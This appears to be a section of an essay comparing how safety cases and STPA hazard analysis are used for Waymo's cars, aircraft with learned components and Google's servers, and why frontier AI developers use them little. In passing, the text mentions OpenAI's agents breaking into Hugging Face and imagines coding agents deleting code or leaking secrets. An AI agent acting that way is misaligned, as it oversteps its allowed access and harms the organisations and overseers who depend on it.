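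The published record therefore shows only limited uptake. Google DeepMind borrowed the structure of a safety case, but outsiders can't tell whether it used the result. Anthropic uses its reports in its decisions and has changed its ratings when the evidence got worse, which is part of what a safety case is for. Neither company has published an example in which writing the argument led it to train a model differently. A developer could provide one by writing the claims before training and recording which parts of the plan it changed because it couldn't defend them.

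## The same methods in self-driving cars, aircraft and Google's server infrastructure

Classical safety methods fit frontier AI poorly, development moves fast, the methods are unfamiliar to developers, and incentives to use them are weak. Because frontier developers face all these obstacles at once, their behaviour alone can't show which matters most. Other industries face only some of them. A self-driving car depends on neural networks but performs a single task. Google's server software changes constantly, and no safety regulator tells the company how to analyse it.

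### Cars that drive themselves

Carmakers had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, before they used neural networks. Under the standard, first published in 2011, engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3), with higher scores worse. They then look up the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) in a table, which amounts to adding the scores. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest level.

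Suppose a fault makes a car drift out of its lane. It could kill someone (severity 3), the car is on the road most days (exposure 4), and an alert driver could easily steer back (controllability 1). The total is 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. Without a driver, nobody can steer back, so controllability becomes 3. That raises the total to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D.

ISO 26262 gives little guidance on machine learning. Its software requirements rely on a reviewer tracing a safety requirement to the code that implements it, which doesn't work for a trained network. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills part of this gap. Under it, developers derive requirements for the learned part from those for the whole vehicle, show that their data suit the car's driving conditions, and argue in writing that the result is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the whole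 driverless vehicle. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment but leaves the choice of technology to the developer.

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal rules, and in 2023 those rules didn't require a safety case for a driverless car. Since 2022, however, the European Union has required any company that wants approval for a fully automated vehicle to give the authorities a documented safety assessment and let them audit how it manages safety.

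Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, published its approach to safety cases before American federal law required one. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out how Waymo argues for its top-level claim, the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo's *A blueprint for AV safety* (2023) divides hazards into three groups, based on the car's architecture, its behaviour on the road and its operation in service. A failed brake sensor would belong to the first group, misjudging a cyclist to the second, and a stranded car that blocks an ambulance to the third.

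Waymo says its safety case also informs decisions. According to slides by Waymo's Trent Victor, before new software goes out to the whole fleet, staff from many departments compare its performance with preset targets and make a recommendation, and a Safety Board gives final approval. Waymo (2025) lists twelve criteria for deciding whether the cars are ready, though it says the industry hasn't agreed on how to build a safety case.

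TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, spent several months auditing Waymo's safety case programme and its remote assistance for cars in difficulty, according to a Waymo statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Safety audit of Waymo comes to some surprising findings* (2025). The audit covered Waymo's methods and processes, so it is better evidence that the company follows a serious procedure than that the cars are safe. The public also can't read Waymo's full safety case. A safety case needs far more detail than such companies usually disclose, according to a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website.

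Waymo's experience is evidence against the broad claim that nobody can write a safety case for a product built on neural networks. It also weakens the claim that frequent software updates make one impossible, since the company reviews each new release against an existing argument. But it supports the narrower claim about general-purpose models. Waymo can say which streets its cars use and what counts as a crash. It can also compare its cars with human drivers, whose accidents police and insurers have recorded for decades, while a chatbot's developer has no comparable record.

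Waymo also had strong reasons to be careful. Even if no law requires a driverless taxi company to write a safety case, the company can lose its whole business when a regulator suspends its permits after an accident. In October 2023 a car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and about three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver.

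### Assuring one learned component

Engineers can use the University of York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, to fit a neural network into a classical safety case. Each of the method's six stages adds argument and evidence to the safety case. Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote the York criticism of safety cases for frontier AI, also worked on AMLAS.

Suppose a railway replaces its doorway sensors with a camera and a neural network that recognises people. In the first stage, engineers describe the network's role and collect the requirements that the hazard analysis has placed on it. In the second, they turn these into something a network can be tested against. With made-up figures, the calculation might go like this:

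- The doors close a million times a year, and on one closing in 200 a passenger is still in the way. That makes 5,000 dangerous closings a year.
- The railway will accept at most one injury in 20 years, or 0.05 a year.
- If the network misses a passenger, the doors still reopen on contact 99 times out of 100. The network can therefore miss 0.05 × 100 = 5 passengers a year.
- Five misses in 5,000 is a miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

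The third stage covers the data, which must include pictures of wheelchairs, umbrellas and winter evenings if the trains will encounter them. In the fourth stage, engineers train the network and record their choices. In the fifth, they test it on pictures kept back from training. By the rule that a claim needs about 3 / p clean trials, they would need to test it on 3,000 varied pictures of passengers in doorways, without a miss, to be 95% confident of meeting the target. The sixth stage covers installation and use, including what the controller should do when the lens is dirty.

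The calculation also assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which a reviewer should challenge. A small child might be both harder for the camera to recognise and too light to make the doors reopen.

Engineers can follow these steps without understanding what each weight in the network does, but they need a hazard analysis of a particular system, from which they derive the network's requirements. An AI developer could follow the same steps for a model that sorts hospital referrals. For a chatbot with no stated use, the engineers would have nothing to write down in the first stage.

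The York researchers wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. Frontier developers also use reinforcement learning, so AMLAS would need changes to cover even a narrow use of their models.

### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which decides what may fly in Europe, has started with the easiest cases of machine learning. Its guidance sorts systems into three levels. A level 1 system assists a person, for instance by pointing out a runway. A level 2 system works in a team with a person and may carry out some decisions under that person's supervision. A level 3 system acts much more independently.

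The second issue of EASA's guidance, from March 2024, covers only the first two levels. It allows supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data, but leaves reinforcement learning for later. The system must finish learning before it enters service, so it cannot keep changing in flight. The applicant must define the operational design domain and show that the training data cover it. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal rules that build on this work, again starting with the first two levels.

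A small collision-avoidance network like those in ACAS Xu is much easier to fit into such a scheme than a frontier model. The 2024 guidance does not cover reinforcement learning, which is enough to exclude frontier models. And nobody can show that text collected from the internet covers every situation in which people will use a chatbot.

EASA's approach supports the view that the classical methods fit frontier models poorly, but the agency draws a different conclusion from this than AI developers do. It doesn't approve a system if the applicant can't produce the required evidence for the type of learning used. This is close to Dobbe's position that a missing specification counts against the product, and it is workable in aviation because airlines can fly without the unapproved system.

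Aircraft makers also have long development schedules, experienced safety engineers and a regulator that can stop them. All these conditions favour the classical methods, so civil aviation provides little evidence about which condition matters most.

Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, report that the US Air Force spent about one to two weeks applying STPA before it tested an aircraft flown by AI. The team took a short course first, and an experienced person guided the analysis. The test flights had a defined purpose and place, so the example isn't evidence about open-ended use. It does suggest that a frontier developer could complete an STPA of one training environment between two releases.

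### Google's pilot on its own servers

Google's site reliability engineers keep services such as Maps running. They usually manage failure with an "error budget", the small amount of downtime a product team is allowed before it has to slow its changes. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain that this stopped being enough because some losses, such as leaks of private data, are unacceptable in any amount, and engineers can't wait for an accident to happen to learn how to prevent it. Google's software had also become too complicated for the usual data-flow diagrams.

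Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). Mylius summarises the pilot that Google described the following year. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months, which is five person-months if "part-time" meant half their hours. They found defects in a service, and finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". People who already knew about the incidents made that judgment, and it would be more convincing if another team had searched the same service using its usual methods.

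Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a typical problem. Google has a program that reduces the computing resources reserved for a service if the service doesn't use them. In 2021 this program received usage figures for a critical service that were far too low, and it calculated a reduction. It was designed to wait several weeks before making the cut so that somebody could object, but nobody had set it up to send a notification. When the time ran out, it cut the resources and caused a serious outage. An STPA would look for this kind of missing feedback.

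A later analysis is stronger evidence because the engineers did it before anyone had built the system. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes a plan for showing road closures on Google Maps. Another organisation would send a file of closures, and the software would compare each file with the previous one and apply the differences. Colleagues had reviewed and approved the design. The slides by Klein and colleagues show how it could go wrong.

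| File | Closures listed | Change from the previous file | Closures on the map afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I-95, 14th Street | Both are new | I-95, 14th Street |
| 2 | I-95, 14th Street, 25th Street | Add 25th Street, but the request fails | I-95, 14th Street |
| 3 | 14th Street, 25th Street | Remove I-95 | 14th Street |

After the third file, 25th Street is closed but the map shows it as open. The software never tries again to add the closure, because 25th Street appears in both of the last two files and so doesn't count as a difference. The designers had assumed that the previous file always matched the map, and this design flaw made the effect of a brief, ordinary failure permanent. Klein and colleagues say that no component failed, but that isn't quite right, because the request to add the closure did fail.

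Klein had asked the developers for an hour and a half of their time. They found three flaws in that session and asked for another. Five engineers eventually spent about 27 hours in total and found seven flaws. That total includes the time spent fixing the flaws, because the team only had to rewrite a document.

### How far STPA spread inside Google

Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that Google has since found hundreds of ways some of its most complex systems could fail, and that analysing each system took a matter of engineer-weeks. The work has covered Google Cloud, the company's internal networks and several products. In Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a Google Cloud engineer combines STPA with experiments in which staff deliberately disturb a running system to see how well it copes.

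*STPA for Program Management* (2025), published by people at Google, describes an STPA of a programme that trains staff to use generative AI. The analysis found that the representatives of each division weren't getting enough support. Yet Google's framework for its frontier models still names no method of hazard analysis.

Teaching STPA was harder than these results suggest. Holthaus recalls in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that training began in 2021 with a class of 40. Teachers used the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example, and engineers replied that it was interesting but didn't seem to apply to pure software. A three-day workshop filled up within days, but about half of the people who registered didn't come. Most who came enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems.

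Google also shortened the method. Its engineers usually complete about 20% of an STPA, because by then they have found so many problems that they stop to fix them. Snover, a senior engineer, says in the podcast that the full version suits a nuclear plant but "doesn't really work for our world". The engineers rank fixes partly by cost, so that a fifth of the expense might remove most of the problems. This is sensible for road closures, but it would be much less reassuring for a system that could cause a catastrophe, since the rarest and worst scenario may be in the part of the analysis that nobody completed.

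The account therefore gives some support to the explanation that cites professional culture. Klein admits to having been an "STPA hater" before coming to support the method, and engineers took it seriously only after seeing examples from their own work. But despite those habits, a few enthusiasts with a senior manager's support were enough to get it started. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who founded site reliability engineering at Google, wanted a way to prevent losses that no error budget could allow, and recruited Snover partly to work on it.

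Akamai, a software company that delivers web content for other companies, has also tried STPA, although like Google it isn't in a safety-critical industry. *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020), a software engineer's post on the blog Surfing Complexity, cites Akamai as proof that such companies can use the method.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares these examples with frontier models in simplified form. "Developer bears the loss" means the company would suffer much of the harm from a failure.

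| | Waymo's cars | Aircraft with learned parts | Google's servers | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded function | Yes | Yes | Mostly, for each system | No |
| Slow release | No, regular software updates | Yes | No | No |
| Staff trained in safety engineering | Yes | Yes | Few at first; Google trained some | Unknown |
| Legal duty | Permits needed, but no federal duty in 2023 to write a safety case | Official approval needed | No safety regulator required STPA | Some reporting and risk assessment, with no compulsory method |
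| Developer bears the loss | Largely | Largely | Largely | Only partly |
| Method adopted | Safety case | Full safety process, with limits on machine learning | STPA, usually shortened | Parts of a safety case; no published STPA by a developer |

Of the possible reasons frontier developers make little use of these methods, speed of development is the one this comparison supports least. Google's engineers work on software that changes constantly, and they found that a short analysis early in a project saved time later. Haste did make their analyses less thorough, so it could explain why a frontier developer would do only a fifth of an STPA, but it doesn't explain well why one would do none.

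A shortage of trained staff doesn't look decisive either, because Google started with two part-time engineers and a class. The lack of a legal duty can't be a sufficient explanation, since neither Google nor Waymo waited for a law that named the method. Law wasn't entirely absent, though, as Klein and colleagues list a breach of legal duties among the losses Google wants to avoid, and Waymo needs permits.

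The remaining explanations are a frontier model's open-ended function and who bears the losses when it fails. Google's servers differ from frontier models in both respects, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Snover's experience is weak evidence against the first explanation. The second most common problem analysts found at Google was that nobody on a team could say what its system was for. STPA helped those teams state a goal, so starting without one didn't prevent the analysis. But a chatbot's developers can't work out its goal in an afternoon, as a team that runs a database can.

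Google fits the explanation that companies use these methods more when they bear the consequences of failure themselves. If Maps sends drivers into a parade, Google gets the blame, and if Google Cloud goes down, its customers may leave. If a frontier model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. Alphabet owns Waymo, Google's servers and Google DeepMind. Waymo and the server teams have gone further with these methods than DeepMind has, though the three have different staff and managers.

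But offshore oil companies are a problem for this explanation. Platforms were extremely valuable assets, yet it took a disaster and a law to make operators adopt safety cases. Bearing the loss may not be enough to make a company analyse hazards if such losses are rare. Google has outages often enough for two engineers to count the ones they could have prevented, and a manager can compare that number with five months of part-time work. Nobody can make the same comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened. If the frequency of losses explains the difference, smaller accidents should make frontier developers more willing to analyse hazards. OpenAI called for structured safety documentation soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which fits this pattern, but this is a single case.

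Four columns are too few to separate at least five possible causes, especially when several tend to occur together. The cases are also ones where the methods were adopted, and a company that tried STPA and gave up would be less likely to present its experience at a conference. Outsiders rely mostly on engineers who want others to use STPA for information about Google, and on Waymo for information about itself.

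Thomas and Young describe an audit that shows how misleading a claim of adoption can be. A government had paid for several years of STPA on an important information system, but a talented team was getting disappointing results. The auditors compared the work with SAE J3307, a standard for STPA published in March 2025 because some government bodies and large companies had begun to require the method. Of the 68 items that applied, the team had not addressed 57 at all and had fully addressed none. It had used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the work. The team had no formal training, no experienced guide and no plan for checking quality.

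The comparison was slightly unfair, because the standard didn't exist when the project began and both auditors have built their careers on STPA. Google's shortened version would probably also fall short of J3307, although it found real flaws. Still, such a standard would let outsiders check whether a developer that says it has done an STPA actually did.

Frontier developers' internal coding agents could help distinguish between the two remaining explanations. These agents have a narrower job than a public chatbot, and the developer itself suffers if one deletes its code or leaks its secrets. If the main obstacle is that others bear the harm from accidents, we would expect developers to adopt hazard analysis for accidents that hurt themselves well before they use it for harm to outsiders. If the main obstacle is open-ended use, we would expect them to adopt it for both kinds of harm from these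 agents and have difficulty only with public chatbots.
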